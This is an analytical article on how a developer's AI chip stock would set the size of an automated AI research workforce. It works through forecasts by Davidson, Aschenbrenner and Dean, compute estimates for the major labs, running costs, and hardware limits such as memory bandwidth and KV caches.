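# Compute as the size of an automated AI research workforce

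## Why chips would take the place of research staff

An AI developer's compute stock is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether owned or rented. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these chips to build AI models, run them for customers and test ideas for better ones. Those ideas have mostly come from human researchers and engineers, so a company that wanted more research done had to hire more people. If AI systems become able to do that work, the company can instead run more copies of a model, up to the limit set by its chips. Several forecasters have concluded that compute would then play the role headcount plays today.

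If they are right, developers with more chips will in effect have more research staff. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast* that at the end of 2024 OpenAI was renting the equivalent of about 460,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly from Microsoft, while xAI had about 200,000. (H100-equivalents express different chips as a number of H100s, usually by arithmetic speed.) It is harder to say whether such a gap would also lead to a gap in research speed.

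### Terms

The models are large language models, which read and write text. *Training* creates a model by having thousands of chips adjust the numbers inside it over weeks or months until its answers improve. *Inference* is running the finished model, and inference compute is the chips used to run it. A model processes text in *tokens*, fragments about the size of a short word. Each token requires a certain amount of computation, so a set of chips can produce a certain number of tokens per second from a given model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* measures the world's supply of AI work by the number of tokens per second that existing chips could produce.

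An *experiment* in this field is also a computation. To test a new training method, a researcher might train one small model with it and another without it, then repeat the comparison with larger models if the method seems to help. Experiment compute means the chips used for these tests, not those used to train the model the company will release. It is a large expense. According to a March 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research compute.

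*Software efficiency* is how much capability a developer's algorithms yield per unit of compute. Better algorithms let the same chips train a stronger model, or run more copies of an equally strong one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that efficiency in both training and inference doubles about every six months.

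*Full automation of AI research* is the point at which AI systems can do every task that human researchers and engineers do at an AI developer. A *researcher copy* is one running instance of such a system doing a researcher's work.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument is short:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Once a developer has trained a model, each further copy costs only the chips that run it.
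3. The experiments that research depends on also run on chips.
4. So a developer's research capacity follows its compute stock.

The case for premise 1 is that AI researchers do their work on computers, so an AI system would not need a robot body or laboratory bench to take it over. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes the job as a cycle of reading the literature, thinking up questions, writing code for experiments and interpreting the results.

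Chips would take the place of research staff only if AI automated all of AI research, because under partial automation the human staff still limit output. Tom Davidson estimated the size of this effect in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks and the human workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), which is 2 when AI does half of the tasks. Output can rise further if AI does its tasks in much greater volume than people did, but the tasks left to humans limit the total. Under Davidson's best guess about how well more work on one task can make up for less on another, the ceiling is the cube of 1/(1 − x), even with unlimited AI labour. That is 8 times the original output when AI does half of the tasks and 64 times when it does three quarters. Davidson derives the formula for the whole economy and applies the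 same logic to research, and he calls the evidence behind his guess only weakly relevant. The exact exponent matters less than the fact that the ceiling rises without limit as x approaches 1, where human labour stops being the scarce input.

Training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could afterwards use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. The developer can also teach one copy the codebase and the open problems, then replicate it instead of training each copy separately.

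A human laboratory grows by recruiting from a small pool, and the pay of the best people reflects how small it is. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay published early in 2026, mentions pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at companies whose staff still number in the single-digit thousands. More money speeds up hiring only to a limited extent. In Davidson's model, human labour in AI software research grows by about 25% a year even after investors grasp what the technology is worth. An automated laboratory could multiply its workforce in a day by moving a block of chips from training to inference.

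Experiments complicate this picture because they use the same stock of chips. Human researchers don't run on chips, so they leave all of a company's chips free for other computation. Each copy of an automated researcher uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. A developer that used all its chips for copies would have a very large staff but no chips left for experiments, and Aschenbrenner himself raises the possibility that automated researchers would sit idle while waiting for their jobs to finish. "Research capacity" in premise 4 therefore has to include both the number of researchers and the amount of experimenting they can do. A larger stock of compute can increase both.

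### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In his well-known passage on the idea, Good described a single ultraintelligent machine and did not discuss hardware or how many such machines an owner could run.

Davidson's 2023 report introduced that question. It extended an earlier forecasting model, Bio Anchors, which estimated when training runs would be large enough to produce AI that matches human professionals. Davidson counts progress in "effective compute", the product of software quality and physical compute, and lets AI systems feed back into both as they take over research tasks. The model counts a task as one that AI could readily automate only if AI is capable of it and there are enough chips to run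 the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. In the simulations, a shortage of chips for running copies rarely held automation back. The report gave more weight to a shortage of compute for experiments. In its account of software research, this compute plays the same role that machines and equipment play in the rest of the economy.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter account of the work, Davidson guesses that AI would go from matching human professionals at cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. His main reason is the large amount of AI labour that would by then be available for AI research.

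A year later, Aschenbrenner made that labour force central to his account. He expected the chips of 2027 to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, compared with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory. This figure already set aside chips for experiments and new training runs. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* described a fictional company following this path month by month. Dean's supplementary forecast gives a small share of the company's chips to running the AI researchers and a much larger share to their experiments. By then, equating chips with staff had become routine. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used only a footnote in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* to compare more inference compute for automated researchers to a bigger pool of researchers.

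As of late 2026, no developer has reached the stage the argument describes. AI systems do a large and growing share of research and engineering work at the leading laboratories, but people direct it, and no laboratory claims full automation. At the start of the year, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* identified choosing what to study as the largest gap, since models wrote most of the code but seldom came up with a research agenda worth following.

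### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the subject tend to treat three claims as one: compute determines how many copies of an AI researcher can run, compute determines how fast research goes, and differences in compute determine how fast one developer progresses relative to another. A reader can accept the first and reject the other two.

The size of the workforce is roughly the number of chips set aside for inference divided by the number needed to run one copy. But the first systems able to replace human experts may have to think at great length to do so, which would raise the number of chips needed to match one person. Forethought works through a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million running systems would do the work of a few thousand people.

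Gains in software efficiency instead lower the divisor, the compute needed to run each copy, as a toy model in the same report shows. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double inference efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and growth speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and growth slows down. In both cases, the workforce has doubled twice on the original hardware. The compute stock therefore determines the number of copies only for a given model, level of efficiency and length of thinking time.

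Estimating research speed from the number of copies requires a theory of how much extra researchers add when experiments are scarce. Aschenbrenner, who is about as optimistic on this point as anyone, expects a million times more research effort to make algorithmic progress about ten times faster. He thinks this estimate is conservative because automated researchers would waste fewer experiments on bugs and choose better ones. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Even so, he expects progress to speed up far less than research effort grows. He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that if research effort mattered so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning ought to contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories than they do. The comparison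 is imperfect because academics lack the laboratories' chips, unpublished methods and pay, but it does suggest that adding researchers alone does little to speed up progress.

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory, so guesses about how much it would speed up research vary widely. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from efficiency gains of roughly 400% a year from human-led research, a figure it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, a tenfold workforce would bring 4,000% a year, which the essay calls unlikely. It also considers gains of 800% and 480%, and a case in which automated researchers find only what people would have found anyway, though much faster. The same compute stock could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how many good ideas remain and how hard they are to find.

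The claim about relative progress needs still more support because it compares two developers. If, purely for illustration, research speed rises as a fixed power of research effort, Aschenbrenner's figures of a million-fold increase in effort and a tenfold speed-up imply a power of one sixth. A developer with twice as many copies as its rival would then do research only about 12% faster. This understates the advantage of having more chips, since his figure holds experiment compute fixed, while a developer with twice as many chips can also double its experiments. The main unknown is how much doubling the experiments would add, which can't be estimated from the number of copies.

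The comparison also assumes that the two developers differ only in their chips, which is seldom true. Davidson and colleagues say that if software improvements alone drove very rapid progress, power would lie with the owners of AI chips *and algorithms*. A follower with half the leader's chips can run just as many automated researchers if its models need half as much compute for the same quality of work. But it could run only half as many experiments of a given size, unless its algorithms also reduced the compute needed for training.

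## How many researcher copies a stock of chips can run

Counting researcher copies takes four numbers:

1. the developer's compute stock, in H100-equivalents
2. the share of that stock that runs automated researchers
3. the tokens per second that one H100-equivalent produces from the model in question
4. the tokens per second that one copy needs

Multiplying the number of chips in the stock by the share used for researchers and by the tokens each chip produces per second gives the researchers' total output. Dividing that total by the speed of one copy gives the number of copies. For example, if a developer has 100,000 H100s and uses a tenth of them for researchers, 10,000 chips run copies. If each chip produces 100 tokens per second, together they produce a million tokens per second, which is enough for 20,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each.

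Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same calculation as A × K / c. K is inference compute, A is software efficiency, and c is the compute needed to run one AI system that can fully replace a human researcher, when such a system first exists. Each copy therefore needs c/A of compute, which is half a chip in the example above. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies. For simplicity, they assume that all inference compute goes to research, so the formula has no term for the researchers' share. To relax this assumption, they suggest dividing c by that share.

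They then add A × K / c to the number of human staff. This only makes sense if each copy does as much work as one person, but a real copy may work much faster or slower.

### From copies to human-equivalents

A developer can run fewer copies at higher speed, but this reduces the chips' total output. Dean calculates both extremes for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), running on 1,000 of the specialised inference chips he expects in 2027. If each chip serves as many copies as its memory can hold, the developer can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If the developer instead spreads the model over groups of ten chips and serves only ten copies from each group, it can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total output falls to about a fifteenth.

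A copy can run for all 168 hours of a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week.

A *human-equivalent researcher* is the amount of AI needed to do as much research in a week as one human researcher does in 40 hours. The number of human-equivalents is the number of copies times their speed relative to a human, times 4.2 if they run around the clock.

For early 2027, Dean projects that the fictional company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. He calls this about 20 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at roughly 11 tokens per second. Elsewhere he equates 500 words per second with 50 times human speed, or 10 words per second for a person. At 20 times human speed, the copies amount to 6 million human-equivalents if they work human hours and about 25 million if they work nonstop.

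Nobody knows how many tokens equal a second of human thought, and other assumptions give very different totals. *Why we need more compute for inference* puts human reading speed at about 6 tokens per second. Using that as the speed of thought would nearly double Dean's numbers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an informal blog estimate, instead starts from how much text current AI agents write to do a day's work. It counts an agent writing 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week as one digital worker. By that standard, the 300,000 copies would equal 690,000 workers if they ran 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million if they ran around the clock.

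Published estimates differ for the same reason. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the tokens a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. It concludes that OpenAI alone had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A few months later, 01.me put the worldwide number at 6.8 million.

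### The training-compute shortcut

An older method divides the computation used to train a model by the computation needed to run it, so it requires no data on chip stocks. The best-known version is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running it would take 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. He took both figures from the range in the Bio Anchors report, whose central estimate of the computation needed to run the system was ten times higher.

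Amodei still uses the shortcut in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he expects the resources that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Dean's projection is compatible with this, because if 6% of the fictional company's chips run 300,000 copies, all of its chips would run 5 million.

For a conventional language model, the shortcut rests on a common approximation that each token takes six operations per parameter in training and two when the finished model runs. The training computation could therefore generate three tokens for every training token, whatever the model's size. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens over four months, or about 10 million seconds. In the next four months, the same chips could generate 90 trillion tokens, enough for 900,000 copies at 10 tokens per second. In practice,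 chips use less of their peak speed when generating text than when training. Dean assumes 10% for inference and 30% to 40% for training, which would reduce the number of copies to between 225,000 and 300,000.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, affect this calculation in two opposing ways. Developers train them by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. This can add a lot of training computation without increasing the computation the finished model needs for each token. Dean expects this and other late-stage training to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to more than 90% in 2027. The shortcut would then give more copies. But reasoning models also use more tokens for each piece of work. If a copy had to write 100 tokens for each token of human thought, the 900,000 human-speed researchers in the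 example would fall to 9,000.

Long contexts lower the number further. Each copy stores a record of everything it has read and written so far, and that record takes up memory on the chip. Dean's 440,000 copies average 20,000 tokens of context each. At 200,000 tokens, which a long research task could easily reach, the same memory would hold about a tenth as many copies. 01.me treats the computation needed for input as roughly zero because agents reuse the stored record instead of processing the text again, but the record still takes up memory.

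Karnofsky could combine all of this into a single figure for the compute needed to run an AI system because he was comparing AI systems with the human brain rather than with a particular model. For today's systems, it is safer to start from the chips a developer has and count the tokens they can process.

### How many chips developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, including rented chips:

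| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI is relatively reliable because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chip types each year in the same proportions as Nvidia's recent sales (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It divides the added power among those types according to how much electricity each draws, then converts the chips into H100-equivalents based on their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a very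 similar figure, 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods give 384,000 and 506,000, and Dean's earlier estimate of 460,000 is between them.

The figure for Anthropic's capacity depends largely on a guess by OpenAI, its competitor. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests this may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

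For the remaining developers, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute the laboratory can use. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Developers also rent chips from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

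These stocks are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. An OpenAI memo gives a lower figure for Anthropic, 3 to 4 gigawatts. If the forecasts are right, OpenAI would have about four times as much computing power as a year earlier, or about 7 million H100-equivalents, which is what Dean projected in 2025 for the leading company at that point.

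### A worked example

This calculation estimates how many researchers OpenAI could have run on its chips at the end of 2025 if it had had a model able to do the job. It starts from 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At Dean's 6% share for early 2027, about 104,000 of them would run researchers.

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so suppose the model uses 1 trillion parameters for each token, which takes about 2 trillion operations. At 10% of peak speed, each H100-equivalent produces about 100 tokens per second. All 104,000 produce about 10 million, enough to run about 104,000 copies at 100 tokens per second each. If a copy at that speed does as much work per hour as a person, as 01.me assumes, running them around the clock gives about 440,000 human-equivalents.

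Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Input | Starting value | Range | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 320,000 to 550,000 |
| Share running researchers | 6% | 1% to 50% | 73,000 to 3.7 million |
| Tokens per second to match one human | 100 | 1,000 down to 10 | 44,000 to 4.4 million |
| Parameters used per token | 1 trillion | 10 trillion down to 0.1 trillion | 44,000 to 4.4 million |

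The compute stock hardly affects the answer, although outside analysts spend the most effort on it. The share ranges from 1%, Dean's estimate for 2024, to 50%, roughly what OpenAI would free up if it stopped serving customers. The last two ranges are only illustrative, but neither is extreme. Forethought's case, in which AI thinks thousands of times more slowly than an expert, would fall well outside them.

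OpenAI could run about 730 human-equivalents if the share, the token requirement and the model size are all at their unfavourable ends, and about 365 million if all three are at their favourable ends. This range of nearly six orders of magnitude somewhat overstates the real uncertainty because the inputs are not independent. A smaller model needs less compute per token, but it would probably need more tokens to do the same research, if it could do it at all. On the other hand, the table holds chip efficiency fixed. Dean's projection implies about 170 tokens per second per H100-equivalent for a 10-trillion-parameter model, 17 times what the method above would give. He assumes chips built for inference and calculates from their memory speed instead of their arithmetic speed.

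The number of copies a stock of chips can run also depends on the date. According to a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so the compute needed per copy has probably fallen more slowly. Even so, a developer that could run a few thousand human-equivalents when it first automated research might run tens of thousands on the same chips a year or two later.

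### Running cost against human wages

A developer would fill its chips with copies only if they were worth their cost. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 per H100-hour in 2024, and rental prices have risen by around 30% in 2026. The starting values above use one H100-equivalent for each working human-equivalent, so an hour of research would cost about $2 at the 2024 price. Milkweed's *Compute as People* gets a similar result from the prices that developers charge for their models. It estimates that about half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, but only on tasks that models can already do.

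The cost can also be far higher. A 10-trillion-parameter model that needs 1,000 tokens per second to match a human would occupy 100 H100s. It would cost $200 an hour, or about $400,000 for a full-time year, so it would be no cheaper than a well-paid researcher.

Longer tasks push costs towards that end because the stored context grows and more attempts fail. If half of all attempts fail, each finished task takes two attempts on average, plus the time someone spends finding out which one worked. The investor Tunguz, commenting on figures from OpenAI, wrote that a 40-fold rise in compute spending had bought three times the work-hours, which would be about 13 times as much spending per hour of work. He also noted that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This is a second-hand summary of one company's data, and the extra spending may have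 bought harder or better work as well as more hours. But the figures suggest that the cost per hour can rise steeply when a developer gives its agents more ambitious tasks.

The cost of tasks of fixed difficulty is falling. Besides Epoch's 13-fold yearly drop in price, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. But while AI labour gets cheap on tasks that models have mastered, it stays expensive on the hardest tasks they can manage. The first automated researchers would work on those hardest tasks, so early copies could cost much more relative to human staff than Milkweed's estimate suggests.

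The rental price also leaves out the revenue the developer could earn by using its chips to serve customers. According to the filing, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. It says it has more demand than its compute can serve. If the customers it turned away were typical, moving a chip from serving customers to running researcher copies would therefore cost Anthropic nearly seven times the chip's running cost in lost revenue. At that rate, the $2 hour of research costs about $14, still far below a researcher's pay, and the $200 hour costs about $1,400.

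## Which hardware measure sets the number of copies

The worked example for OpenAI assumed that chips reach 10% of their peak arithmetic speed when they write text. That percentage stands in for physical limits that vary with the chip, the model and the length of the task. Four properties of the hardware matter:

- *arithmetic speed*, the number of operations a chip can perform per second
- *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which data moves from a chip's memory to its processors
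- *memory capacity*, the amount of data that fits in that memory
- *interconnect*, the links that carry data between chips

H100-equivalents usually measure only arithmetic speed, but bandwidth is often the tighter limit when a model writes text. Two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run quite different numbers of copies.

### Reading and writing text

A language model handles a request in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole prompt at once. In *decode*, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In both stages, the chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its processors and perform about two operations per parameter for every token.

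During prefill, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. During decode for a single user, the chip fetches each parameter, performs two operations with it, and must fetch it again for the next token. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* analyzes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and fetching the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so the processors are busy about 0.2% of the time.

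Measurements on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, show the same difference. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), lowering the processor's clock speed slowed prefill, but the multiplications that take up most of decode were limited by memory access at any clock speed.

Developers reduce this waste by *batching*, which means fetching each parameter once and using it for many copies. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short contexts:

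time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

For each token, the chip takes Np/B to read the model's parameters from memory and 2Nb/C to do the arithmetic for the whole batch, where N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, b is the number of copies in the batch, B is memory bandwidth and C is arithmetic speed. The two times are equal when b = pC/(2B), whatever the size of the model. On an H100 with 8-bit parameters, that is about 295 copies. Until the batch reaches this size, adding a copy doesn't slow the others down. After that, the chip's total output stops growing, so each additional copy makes all of them slower.

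Long contexts change the result. Engineers call each copy's stored context its *KV cache*, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. To write a token, the chip has to read the copy's whole cache as well as the parameters. Copies share parameters but have separate caches, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads. The caches also take up memory, which may fill up long before the batch reaches 295.

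Arithmetic can become the limit again if copies read much more than they write. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The rack uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle to process other users' prompts. When each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, arithmetic becomes the limit above about 870 simultaneous users. With 25,000 tokens of input, the threshold falls to about 130 users.

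Epoch estimates that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. The estimate probably overstates the loss for research agents, because it treats every request as new, while agents reuse their caches between steps. This reuse moves the limit back towards bandwidth.

### The calculation for AI 2027's chip

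Dean imagines a 2027 inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. It counts as 100 H100s by arithmetic speed and 200 by bandwidth. The GB200 rack in Epoch's model is comparable, with 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth, and Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of those racks by the end of 2025.

Dean's larger number of copies, 440,000 on 1,000 chips, comes from filling each chip's memory:

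1. The model's 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB at 4 bits each.
2. After a reserve of 1.8 TB for other purposes, 11 TB is left for KV caches.
3. Dean allows room for 440 copies, which is 25 GB per copy.
4. For each token, the chip reads the parameters and all the caches, 16 TB in total. At 720 TB/s, it can do this 45 times per second.

The speed of 45 tokens per second depends mostly on the ratio of memory bandwidth to memory capacity. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory, so when its memory is full, each copy generates about 42 tokens per second.

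In the fast setting, ten chips share one model and serve ten copies. Together the chips have 7,200 TB/s of bandwidth and read about 5.3 TB to produce one token for each copy, so each copy runs at 1,350 tokens per second. Total output falls to about a fifteenth, because the chips read about 525 GB per token when ten copies share each reading of the parameters, compared with 36 GB when 440 copies share it.

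In general, if W is the size of the parameters and k is the size of one copy's cache, a chip's output is B/(W/b + k) tokens per second. Spreading the model over more chips raises the speed of each copy without changing output per chip, as long as the batch stays the same size. Dean's actual projection for early 2027, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, fits this formula if groups of four chips serve 300 copies each:

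| Chips per group | Copies per group | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 1,000 chips | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 45 | 440,000 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 230 | 75,000 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.35 million |

Moving from the first row to the second makes each copy five times faster and reduces total output by only 13%. A developer can therefore make each copy much faster before the loss of output becomes large.

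One of the calculation's three weak points is the size of the caches. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens of context, 250 layers and a width of 50,000 numbers per layer. Storing a key and a value of that width for every token in every layer takes 250 GB per copy at 4 bits per number, ten times the 25 GB he allows. Without compression, each chip would hold 44 copies instead of 440, and total output would fall to a tenth.

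This mistake may not matter much, however, because compression is standard. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a method called latent attention, which stores one compact set of numbers per token per layer and derives the keys and values from it. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's version uses 1,152 bytes per token per layer. At that size, a 250-layer model would need less than 6 GB for 20,000 tokens, although a model as wide as Dean's might need a larger set of numbers.

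Another weak point is that Dean assumes the chip uses its full bandwidth and doesn't check whether it can do the arithmetic fast enough. Writing 19,800 tokens per second with 10 trillion parameters takes about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, twice what 100 H100s can do at 8 bits. The chip could just manage this if it ran 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit and wasted nothing. But when Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, it found that they reached only about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. At those percentages, Dean's chip would write about 6,500 tokens per second if limited by 8-bit arithmetic and 5,900 if limited by bandwidth, each about a third of his figure. The 30% includes time spent moving data between chips, so a single large chip might do better.

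Dean also assumes that the links between chips are good enough not to slow anything down, which is a problem for the fast setting. Chips that share a model have to combine their partial results several times in each layer, and the next step can't start until they finish. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, or 1,000 per token in a 250-layer model. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange would have to take less than 0.74 microseconds, even if reading memory took no time. Erdil estimates that a message between two neighbouring Nvidia chips takes about 1 microsecond, and an exchange involves several messages. His rough formula gives 4.3 milliseconds of communication per token for ten chips, which would slow the copies from 1,350 tokens per second to about 200. Copies on groups of four chips would run at about 160 instead of 230.

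These delays limit how fast any one copy can run, however many chips a developer has. In Erdil's model, adding chips speeds up a copy until the extra communication starts to slow it down. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the fastest group is 26 H100s, which generates at most 234 tokens per second. For large models, the top speed grows only with the cube root of bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would double it. Designs with fewer exchanges per layer or faster links would help more.

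### How model design moves the limit

Latent attention saves memory, but it takes about four times as many operations in the attention part of the model, which looks back over the context, because the chip computes directly with the compressed numbers. Meng and Pan calculate that DeepSeek's version performs about 242 operations for each byte it reads. Nvidia's H800 can do up to 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so bandwidth is still the limit, but only narrowly. The H20-3e has more bandwidth and much less arithmetic speed. It can do only 31 operations per byte, so compressing the cache makes arithmetic the limit on that chip.

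To get around this, they designed a form of attention that can use either a compressed or an expanded cache with the same parameters. They converted a DeepSeek model to it and ran it on eight H20-3e chips. The expanded version produced 22% to 35% more output than the compressed one at the same batch size. Part of the gain came from splitting the expanded cache across the eight chips, whereas each chip has to store the compressed cache in full. The number of copies a chip can run therefore also depends on how well the developer has adapted its model to that chip.

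Most leading open models also use a *mixture of experts*, which divides parts of each layer into many small networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the chips must still store every expert and, when the batch is large, read nearly all of them. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-R1, Erdil's formula implies that the chips must read about 64% of the experts for a batch of 32 copies and 96% for a batch of 100.

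A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch before arithmetic becomes the limit. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that an H100 GPU with 4-bit parameters needs about 148 users for a conventional model, but about 4,700 for DeepSeek-R1. A server with eight GPUs has enough memory for the caches of only about 2,200 users with 32,000 tokens of context each. The server reaches about 0.6% of its peak arithmetic speed. DeepSeek's own system spreads the experts over 144 GPUs and pools the requests of thousands of users, which raises this to 20–25%.

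The 10% in the OpenAI example lies between these two results. A laboratory running tens of thousands of copies could fill large groups of chips and get closer to DeepSeek's efficiency, but a small developer with the same number of chips per copy might not.

*Speculative decoding* also uses idle arithmetic capacity to produce more text. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Epoch estimates the gain at a factor of 3 for decode and 1.6 to 2 overall. Like batching, it helps only until arithmetic becomes the limit.

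### The H20 against the H100

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US export limits. Tom's Hardware lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth and 96 GB of memory. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 3.35 TB/s and 80 GB. That arithmetic speed is for a mode that skips zeros, which Yuan and Long say deployed language models don't use, so the comparable speed is half that, 1,979 trillion. The H20 therefore has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119% of its bandwidth and 120% of its memory.

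A stock of 100,000 H20s counts as 15,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic and 119,000 by bandwidth, an eightfold difference. To see which is closer to the truth, suppose that each chip runs a conventional model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits, which takes up 30 GB. The following figures assume peak speeds and ignore the arithmetic of attention:

| Use of one chip | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
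|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single copy with a 2 GB cache (tokens per second) | 105 | 125 | 1.19 |
| Copies at 42 tokens per second, 2 GB cache each | 25 | 33 | 1.32 |
| Copies at 42 tokens per second, 0.1 GB cache each | 500 | 118 | 0.24 |
| Prompt tokens read per second | 33,000 | 4,900 | 0.15 |

With large caches, the H20 runs more copies than the H100 because it has more memory to hold the caches and can read them faster. With small caches, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 42 copies, and adding more slows them all down. Shrinking each cache from 2 GB to 0.1 GB lets the H100 run 20 times as many copies but the H20 fewer than four times as many. So the more a developer compresses its contexts, the less useful its H20s are compared with H100s.

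Discussions of export policy often leave these conditions out. Before the H20's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, says without qualification that the H20 is 20% faster for inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* limits the advantage to particular workloads, including a 25% shorter wait between tokens at low batch sizes. The 20% figure is close to the difference in bandwidth, so it should hold only where bandwidth limits speed.

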